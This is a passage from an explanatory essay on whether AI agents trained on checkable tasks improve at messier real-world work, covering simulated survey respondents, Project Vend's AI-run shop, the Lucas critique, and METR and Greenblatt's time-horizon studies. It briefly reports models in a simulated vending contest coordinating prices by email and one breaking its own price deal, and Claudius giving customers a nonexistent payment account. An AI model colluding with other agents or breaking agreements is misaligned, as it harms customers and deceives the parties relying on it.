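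For each participant, the researchers gave a language model some of this information and had it answer as that person would. They kept back the answers they were testing and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, which gave these results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey:

| Method | Answers that matched the person's own |
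|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

This project's best-known figure, 85%, comes from an earlier version. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that the figure means the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own two weeks later, not that 85% of the answers were right. By the same calculation, the best simulation in the table scores 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5), but always giving the most common answer scores 75%. It is more informative to compare raw accuracy against that baseline. The best simulation is 13.5 points above it and people's own consistency is 20.2 points above it, so the simulation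 covers about two thirds of the gap.

The gain came from facts about particular people. A model given only someone's demographic group did little better than one that gave everybody the same answer. A model given just a fifth of the interview still reached 67.1%.

The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did in games involving money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice missed by 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players were also more inclined than real players to choose whatever earned the most.

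Simulated populations were also too uniform. When the simulations used only demographic facts, their answers varied 70% as much as real people's, and adding the interview and survey raised this to 87%. Simulated people's opinions also followed their politics too closely, so a political campaign that practised on them would meet too few voters with unexpected combinations of views.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a small model that predicts how groups divide their answers to survey questions, without simulating separate individuals. On new questions, it put about 4.7% of answers in the wrong category, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, a general model. On unseen questions from surveys it had trained on, its error was 4.5%, but giving every group the national result produced an error of only 5.6%. Errors this small would be acceptable for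 many purposes, but most of that accuracy comes from the national figure, which somebody had to get by asking people.

### Predicting experiments

Developers of persuasion or teaching agents need to know how people's answers change after a message or lesson. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states in its title that realistic answers don't show that a simulation can predict this change. A simulation might correctly show that 40% of people support a tax but wrongly predict how many would support it after hearing an argument.

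Researchers can test simulated people directly by using them to predict the results of past experiments. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as participants who had seen each version of the material, then predicted each effect by comparing the average answers between versions. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters. The result held for unpublished studies that the model could not have read. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

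That is strong evidence that a model can rank messages by their effect on survey answers, but weaker evidence that it can predict the size of those effects. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the best simulation's effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times too large. By the sample-size formula for the appointment letters, a researcher who planned a trial using the simulated effects would recruit about a 24th of the people needed (4.9² ≈ 24). In one of the five experiments, simulations based on demographic facts produced a statistically significant effect, although real people showed no clear effect.

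Experiments on what people do outside a survey are a harder test. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report that a language model predicted the results of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy. Its predictions were less reliable for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The model may also have been trained on descriptions of some of these experiments, so its accuracy on new ones could be lower.

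Models predict human behavior better when they are trained on more human data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training data.

Researchers can also combine simulated and real people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable as substitutes and studies using a model's predictions alongside human data. In a common version of this method, researchers simulate a large sample and survey a few hundred of the same people. If the simulation gives 60% support among those few hundred but their real answers give 52%, researchers subtract 8 points from the result for the large sample. When simulated and real answers have a correlation of 0.6,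 this can cut the number of real people needed by about a third (0.6² = 36%). Even a biased simulation can then save money without biasing the result, but researchers still need to survey some real people.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a business combines software, people and consequences that last for months. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, built *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulated vending machine business, to test whether agents could stay consistent over long periods. Each job is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over a run. According to The Decoder, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and takes about 2,000 actions over five to ten hours. When it emails a wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply.

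Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried a real shop in *Project Vend*. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers for about a month in 2025. Andon's staff restocked the fridge and secretly played the wholesaler.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts. One customer pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius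 agreed and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

In the second phase, newer models ran the shop with better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business grew to three cities. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. A second agent, brought in as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

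New kinds of failure replaced some of the old ones. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to lock in a price for a large onion purchase in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic handed a version of the shop to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, the agents started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish as the business went broke. The journalists were trying to break the system, so ordinary customers would probably have done less damage.

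Nobody has run the same model with the same tools in both shops, so these results don't measure the gap between them. They do show what the first simulation left out. Its designers had no reason to include a fashion for tungsten cubes or an employee who wanted to trade onions. Anthropic says it ran the real shop partly because of this variety of unexpected situations.

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and draws on real deployments. It includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In another version, several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three recent models began coordinating their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished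 with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Other developers have built simulated online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers several vending sites, notes that it is hard to tell from the final balance alone why an agent did well or badly. A developer can find out more easily in a simulation by going back to, say, day 40, changing one decision and rerunning the rest of the year.

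Real deployments have grown too. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and an AI manager that had $100,000 to spend. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the spread to AI-run stores and cafes. Each deployment can supply realistic surprises for the next simulation, but only as fast as they occur in a real business.

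### When people adapt to a new policy

If a developer had trained simulated customers on every conversation from Claudius's first month, those customers would mostly have asked for discounts. By the second phase, Claudius was a better shopkeeper, so real customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts and had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price.

The economist Robert Lucas made this objection, now called the Lucas critique, to economic models in 1976. A model fitted to past behaviour reflects how people responded to the policies of the time. People may respond differently to a new policy, so the model's predictions of its effects may be wrong, and the government needs those predictions to decide whether to adopt it.

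Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. In a simplified economy, suppose that

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for decades. In years when inflation reaches 4%, employers mistake rising prices for rising demand and hire more workers, so unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. A model fitted to these records predicts that permanent 4% inflation would keep unemployment at 4%. But once people expect 4% inflation, employers stop making that mistake, and unemployment returns to 5%. Simulating a million years with this model would repeat its error, because the records contain no period in which people expected higher inflation.

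Goodhart's law describes a similar failure, but the Lucas critique applies even if nobody is trying to improve a score.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and know, then work out how they would respond to a new rule. Language models have an advantage over a curve fitted to old data because a simulated person can read about a policy that has never existed and reason about it. *Conditional Endorsement* mentions a simulation of universal basic income among more than 10,000 agents. But basic income affects people through money and incentives, and Park's simulations predicted choices about money no better than a simple average did. Simulated reactions are best treated as hypotheses until someone checks them against a real policy change.

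### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour that a sound bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and so make it fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Other predictions prevent what they predict, as when enough drivers stay at home after a warning of heavy traffic that the roads stay clear.

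Suppose a walk-in clinic has a 60-minute wait on Mondays and starts to publish a forecast. Each minute in the forecast keeps enough people away to shorten the wait by half a minute:

actual wait = 60 − 0.5 × forecast

The clinic's old records suggest a forecast of 60 minutes, but publishing it cuts the wait to 30. If the clinic forecasts 30 the next week, the wait is 45. Updating the forecast each Monday eventually brings it to 40 minutes, which is correct because a forecast of 40 produces a wait of 40. If people reacted so strongly that each extra minute in the forecast cut the wait by more than a minute, the forecasts would swing between extremes and never settle. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect of forecasts on outcomes "performative prediction" and proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles if the reaction is weak enough.

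A simulator can include such reactions, but somebody has to know how strong they are. The clinic can't estimate the 0.5 from its old records, because it had never published a forecast. It could measure the effect by publishing forecasts on only some Mondays, chosen at random. A widely used AI system has the same problem with its own advice. If thousands of copies buy a share on Thursday because it usually rises on Fridays, much of the rise will happen on Thursday.

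### Will better agents build better copies?

In his Understanding AI essay, Lee argues that white-collar work has its own sim-to-real gap because almost every such job involves other people and the wider world, which he calls almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Patel is more hopeful about the software. Once agents are good enough at coding, he expects them to build accurate clones of websites and office programs, and computer use should then improve quickly. Rebuilding a whole application would also give them good practice at coding. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) shows the idea working on a small scale. A language model translates existing training environments into much faster code. The method then checks the translation partly by training an agent in one version and running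 it in the other. This check is possible because the original is also a program, which a developer can run as often as necessary.

Developers can't run a customer that way. Patel himself doesn't think anyone can recreate an election or a new business inside a data centre. Zhou's results also suggest that simulated people won't automatically improve as models do, although the models tested are now old.

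However, Lee's "almost impossible" is too strong for averages. A simulation that can rank survey messages nearly as well as an experiment would be useful to an agent learning to write them. His claim is better supported for individuals and for anything that depends on how people respond to incentives.

Information from real people seems to matter more than a stronger model. Park's team trained a 27-billion-parameter model on some participants' answers and tested it on others. It matched 62.2% of a new person's answers when given only demographic facts about them, and 75.2% when given interviews and surveys. The second result was higher than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 achieved without that training. AI can help collect such information, as the automatic interviewer did, but participants still received $60 each for the interview and first round of tests.

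A simulated office for training a letting agent could contain excellent copies of the email program, the accounts and the tenancy rules, and a verifier could confirm that a letter about unpaid rent gives the right sum and deadline. But whether the tenant pays, argues or moves out would depend on a simulated tenant, and a developer could check how realistic that tenant is only by comparing its replies with those of real tenants.

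## Does skill trained on checkable tasks carry over to work that is hard to check?

A model may not need any practice with tenants before it writes to real ones. Training on mathematics and code might teach it skills that are useful everywhere, such as breaking a problem into parts and detecting its own mistakes, and the text it learned from already contains a great deal about people. Karpathy listed this kind of generalisation as one of two routes for tasks that no program can check. If it works well, developers will not need a separate verifier for each field.

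### One curve or many?

The hopeful view is based on what happened when language models were trained on more varied text. Early models were trained on a narrow range of writing and could do little outside it. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages on many subjects, and it could answer questions about a passage and produce rough summaries, though nobody had trained it specifically for either. Reinforcement learning may now be at a similarly narrow stage. Developers began with subjects such as competition mathematics and coding and are adding many kinds of office work. With enough variety, learning general problem-solving should work better than learning the tricks of each task.

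Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, claims that every capability the company can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has so far followed the same curve. The open-ended tasks are coding problems in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on them reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue, but suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

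Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, disagrees with the underlying assumption. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives his list of 14 common mistakes in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Three of them are "assuming capabilities arrive together", treating AI research as just programming, and treating it as just hill-climbing (improving a score by small steps).

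Someone who shares Ord's doubts could accept all of Anthropic's graphs. The company's claim covers only the capabilities it can measure, and the problems that stop a developer from training on a task often stop anyone from measuring progress on it too. Anthropic's internal figures also come from coding and AI research, where Claude can usually run something and see what happens. They don't include Patel's examples, such as building a business or winning a court case. Each of these happens once, and a model that has made thousands of attempts at short tasks has had no practice at learning from a single attempt that lasts two years.

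Some evidence suggests that models are poor at learning from a few attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, they had shown little sign of learning from experience. This weakness is separate from poor transfer, but it would matter most in the same jobs.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

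The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in coding, and one in knowledge-intensive subjects. They also compared 18 open models that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning with the versions from before that training. The tests were 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law, finance and medicine.

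Skill passed easily between mathematics and code, but not to the other subjects. Among the 18 existing models, those trained only on code gained 9.5 percentage points in coding and 15.4 in mathematics. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 in the knowledge-intensive subjects. In the controlled experiment, the copies trained on mathematics and on code both got worse at those subjects.

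The researchers conclude that training helps mainly where a new task needs similar reasoning. Several details make this less certain:

- The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems also got worse at knowledge-intensive subjects, though it improved at mathematics. If direct practice didn't help, it isn't surprising that practice on mathematics didn't either. With only 1.5 billion parameters, the model may have lacked the necessary facts, and practice at reasoning doesn't supply facts.
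- Some scores are too low to measure knowledge. One finance model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so a model guessing at random would get about a third right. The scoring software was probably rejecting answers because of their format.
- The results vary enormously. Three of the 18 models used the Absolute Zero method, in which a model sets its own programming problems. The 3-billion-parameter version lost 6 points in coding and gained 3 elsewhere, the 7-billion version gained 30 in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, and the 14-billion version gained 25 in coding and 24 elsewhere.
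- The starting model matters. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a small Llama model, its scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, whereas the original model's had fallen by 1.8.

Eight of the 18 existing models scored lower than their starting versions in the areas they had been trained on, so some of the training was poor.

The study is good evidence that narrow training on a small model doesn't reliably improve its answers about law or medicine. It doesn't test the hopeful view, which is about training much larger models on a great variety of tasks at once. Hu and colleagues did find that gains carried over no better in larger versions, but their largest model had 32 billion parameters.

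### Messier software tasks

METR, which ran the study of AI-written patches with project maintainers, also tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

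To test whether this trend would hold for less tidy work, the researchers scored about 100 of their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the situation changed while the agent was working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, and they saw no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off.

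This suggests that models do worse on messy tasks but improve on them just as fast. However, software scored every task in the collection, including the messiest, so the researchers could always tell how well the agent was doing, even when the agent may not have been able to. The study therefore doesn't cover work such as planning a diet or managing a hospital, and its newest models date from early 2025. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

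They also read a sample of failed attempts. Agents seemed to struggle most when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given. This suggests that checkability also helps agents while they are doing a task, apart from any benefit in training.

### Checking while working

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compares METR's tasks with software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He estimates that AI time horizons are about 20 times longer on the second group. He had previously expected a factor of about four, and he considers a factor well over 100 plausible.

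METR's results allow a rough conversion of the factor of 20 into success rates. A model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so making a task five times shorter improves the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. If success falls with length in the same way on easily checked tasks, a factor of 20 improves the odds to about 13:1. A model that completes half of METR's tasks at a given length would then complete about 93% of easily checked tasks of the same length.

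The estimate is the judgement of one researcher, Greenblatt, based partly on demonstrations by others and partly on his own projects. He set agents two software tasks that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Greenblatt has not said exactly what the tasks were, so others can't repeat the comparison.

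He gives two reasons for the difference. Developers can train models on tasks that are easy to check, and an agent can also check its own work while doing such a task. The second advantage can be very large. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time. If it can't detect mistakes, it completes the whole task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If a test reveals each mistake and the agent can retry that step once, then with no more skill it gets each step right 99.75% of the time and completes the task 95% of the time.

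Greenblatt also compares tasks that an agent can check for itself, tasks that only its trainer can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Forecasting an event whose outcome the trainer knows but the model doesn't is an example of the second kind. He thinks performance drops a lot from the first kind to the second, but much less from the second to the third.

If he is right, much of software's advantage comes from feedback during the work. An agent managing a hospital might do badly even if its training had transferred perfectly, because no error message appears when a plan for the wards is wrong. The small further drop is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that skill from training carries over well to work nobody can check, or that training helps less than expected when the agent can't check its own work.

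### Is judgement improving as fast?

Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree about judgement, the ability to make sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious. Greenblatt thinks it is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities and doesn't carry over very well between fields. He suggests that outside heavily trained fields it improves mainly through the initial training on text, where progress may be two to three times slower than AI progress overall. Poor judgement was the biggest obstacle in his attempts to automate safety research. The agents made somewhat bad choices or judged something to be good when it wasn't.

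Anthropic tried to measure judgement using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

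With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. As Anthropic points out, the test doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers, because it includes only moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. The test also concerns single steps, and choosing what to do next in a debugging session is much easier to assess afterwards than choosing which problem is worth a year's work.

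In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They designed all the experiments themselves. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. The agents were very good at research with a score to aim for, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the experiment did not test whether agents could decide what the score should be. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

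### Work that experienced people graded

Both METR's and Greenblatt's comparisons stay close to software. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied a much wider range of work. They had GPT-4 go through a US government database of the tasks in each occupation and select those where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They wrote examples of more than 6,000 of these tasks, collected answers from 41 models, and asked people with experience of the work to rate each answer from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes.

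Models reached this standard 60% of the time. If practice on checkable tasks gave models a large advantage in the same field, computing and mathematics should have come near the top, but they did not:

| Kind of work | Answers acceptable without changes | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
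| Community and social service | 61.5% | 11.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Law | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The computing tasks were longer than most, and models tend to do worse on longer tasks. Management is a fairer comparison because its tasks took people almost as long, and models scored nearly the same on them as on the computing tasks. Newer models also improved by similar amounts across most kinds of work.

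The study's design may explain why the advantage in computing disappeared. Each task had to fit into a single prompt with all the necessary information, and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. A coding agent normally runs its program, reads the errors and tries again, but here a model could only write an answer, without the feedback that Greenblatt considers so important. The result is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it, since the computing tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

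The ratings also measure how good an answer looks. An experienced social worker can judge whether a plan for supporting a family is sensible, but the rating doesn't depend on what happens to the family. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out repeated interaction with other people and work that involves opening and editing files.

OpenAI's GDPval has a similar limitation, though its tasks are more realistic. It covers 44 occupations, and in its public set of 220 tasks, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Gizmodo reports that in the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the experts would score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, it would score 55%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

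A GDPval task begins with a request and supporting files and ends with a finished product, such as a report or a set of slides. Much office work takes this form, and models' rapid progress on it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they improve only where a program can check the answer. But in these tasks somebody has already decided what the client needs and gathered the relevant files. The model doesn't have to persuade a reluctant colleague to send the sales figures, revise a plan after the client rejects it, or deal with the results six months later. Such a test could compare two letters from a letting agent about unpaid rent, but it could not show which one would get the rent paid.

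Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so high benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work.

### Other explanations for the uneven progress

Checkability might not be the main cause of the differences. Coding is easy to check, but it is also profitable for companies, has huge numbers of examples online, and is already done on a computer. METR faced this problem with MirrorCode, a set of tasks on which agents do better than on METR's usual tasks. METR suggested that agents may do better because MirrorCode has precise, checkable specifications, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or for both reasons.

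One researcher tried to separate these causes using METR's usual tasks. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and answered about 25 yes-or-no questions about the task, such as whether an agent could check its own score with little effort and whether the task needed new ideas. The researcher then compared the answers with how much better or worse four recent models had done on each task than its length predicted. None of the features related to checking made a clear difference. The only feature that reached statistical significance was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, and it barely did so, on one of three measures.

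This null result doesn't show that checkability is unimportant. Software could score every task in the collection, and most tasks came from programming and closely related fields. The tasks therefore varied little in checkability, which would make its effect hard to detect. The researcher still believes that the unevenness is real, and guesses that models do best on tasks close to their training or on those they can improve step by step. Both features are common in checkable work, so their effects will be hard to separate from the effect of checkability.

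Another experiment suggests that a task can look uncheckable because the attempts are still so poor. Its author asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper in which two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. One program argues for the right answer, the other argues for a wrong one, and a third judges between them. The author wrote 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

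Almost every attempt to reproduce the experiment failed until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but pass-or-fail scoring made the ability seem to arrive suddenly. Some intermediate models came close but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which turned the two opponents into partners.

A simple calculation shows why steady progress can look so sudden. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements with the same probability, independently of the others:

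| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but a user who needs the whole experiment to work would hardly notice it. Going from 90% to 99% is a much smaller improvement, but it can turn a model that usually fails at the whole experiment into one that usually succeeds. So a researcher who finds every new model's ideas unusable might be missing real progress towards usable ones.

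The same problem affects training. A verifier would have scored very bad attempts at the debate experiment about the same, as with the attempts of Verma's small model, but later attempts would have earned different scores on the 14 requirements. Some work that looks unsuitable for reinforcement learning today may become suitable as models improve, without a new kind of verifier.

But this is only one task, with three attempts per model, and an expert could write the 14 requirements because the original paper had already described the correct result. A better-designed diet would still take years to test. The argument works best for tasks that experts can divide into parts and judge by reading, such as reproducing research or drafting a contract.

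### A gap in level, speed or measurement

The consequences depend heavily on whether hard-to-check work has a lower starting point or also improves more slowly. Suppose a model's time horizon is 20 times longer on easily checked tasks than on hard-to-check ones, and the longer horizon doubles every four months, which is Anthropic's figure for the recent trend. The future of the shorter horizon then depends on its own doubling time:

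| | It also doubles every 4 months | It doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Difference now | 20 times | 20 times |
| Difference in two years | 20 times | 160 times |
| Time until hard-to-check tasks reach today's level on easy ones | 17 months | 35 months |

If only the level differs, even a factor of 20 means a delay of less than a year and a half, but the gap keeps growing if the speed also differs. Greenblatt thinks progress on the easily checked tasks is already faster than steady doubling, which would widen the gap further.

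Within software, there is fairly good evidence that models perform worse on tasks that are hard to check. METR found lower success on messier tasks, and Greenblatt estimates a much larger gap. The evidence that models also improve more slowly on such tasks is weaker. METR found that performance improved at about the same pace on messier and tidier tasks, and the workers' ratings rose by similar amounts across most occupations. However, Greenblatt's impression is that judgement improves slowly, and METR found inconclusive evidence that test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance of patches.

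Time horizons can also be misleading when comparing how fast models improve. When Mertens and colleagues pooled all their models, success fell only slightly on longer tasks. If models complete tasks of a given length half the time, they would complete tasks ten times longer 43% of the time, compared with about 25% on METR's tasks by the same calculation. Raising success from 50% to 57% therefore makes the time horizon ten times longer, compared with only 1.8 times longer on METR's tasks. So although the horizon in the workers' study doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's, models weren't necessarily improving faster at ordinary office work. The researchers prefer to report the success rate, which rose from about 60% to 70% on tasks lasting an hour and a half between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

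The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. The top of that range is close to Greenblatt's factor of 20, so a comparison between fields could be badly wrong if it used beginners' times in one and experts' times in the other.

Errors in measurement can make the gap look too large or too small. Pass-or-fail judgements can hide progress on difficult work, as they did in the debate experiment. Ratings by people who only read the finished product can hide failures, because a convincing plan that fails in practice may score as well as one that succeeds. Several sets of results now show rapid improvement well beyond mathematics and code on work that experts can judge by reading. Nobody has comparable results for court cases won, patients kept healthy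 or businesses that survive, so the claim that all capabilities rise together remains untested for those outcomes.
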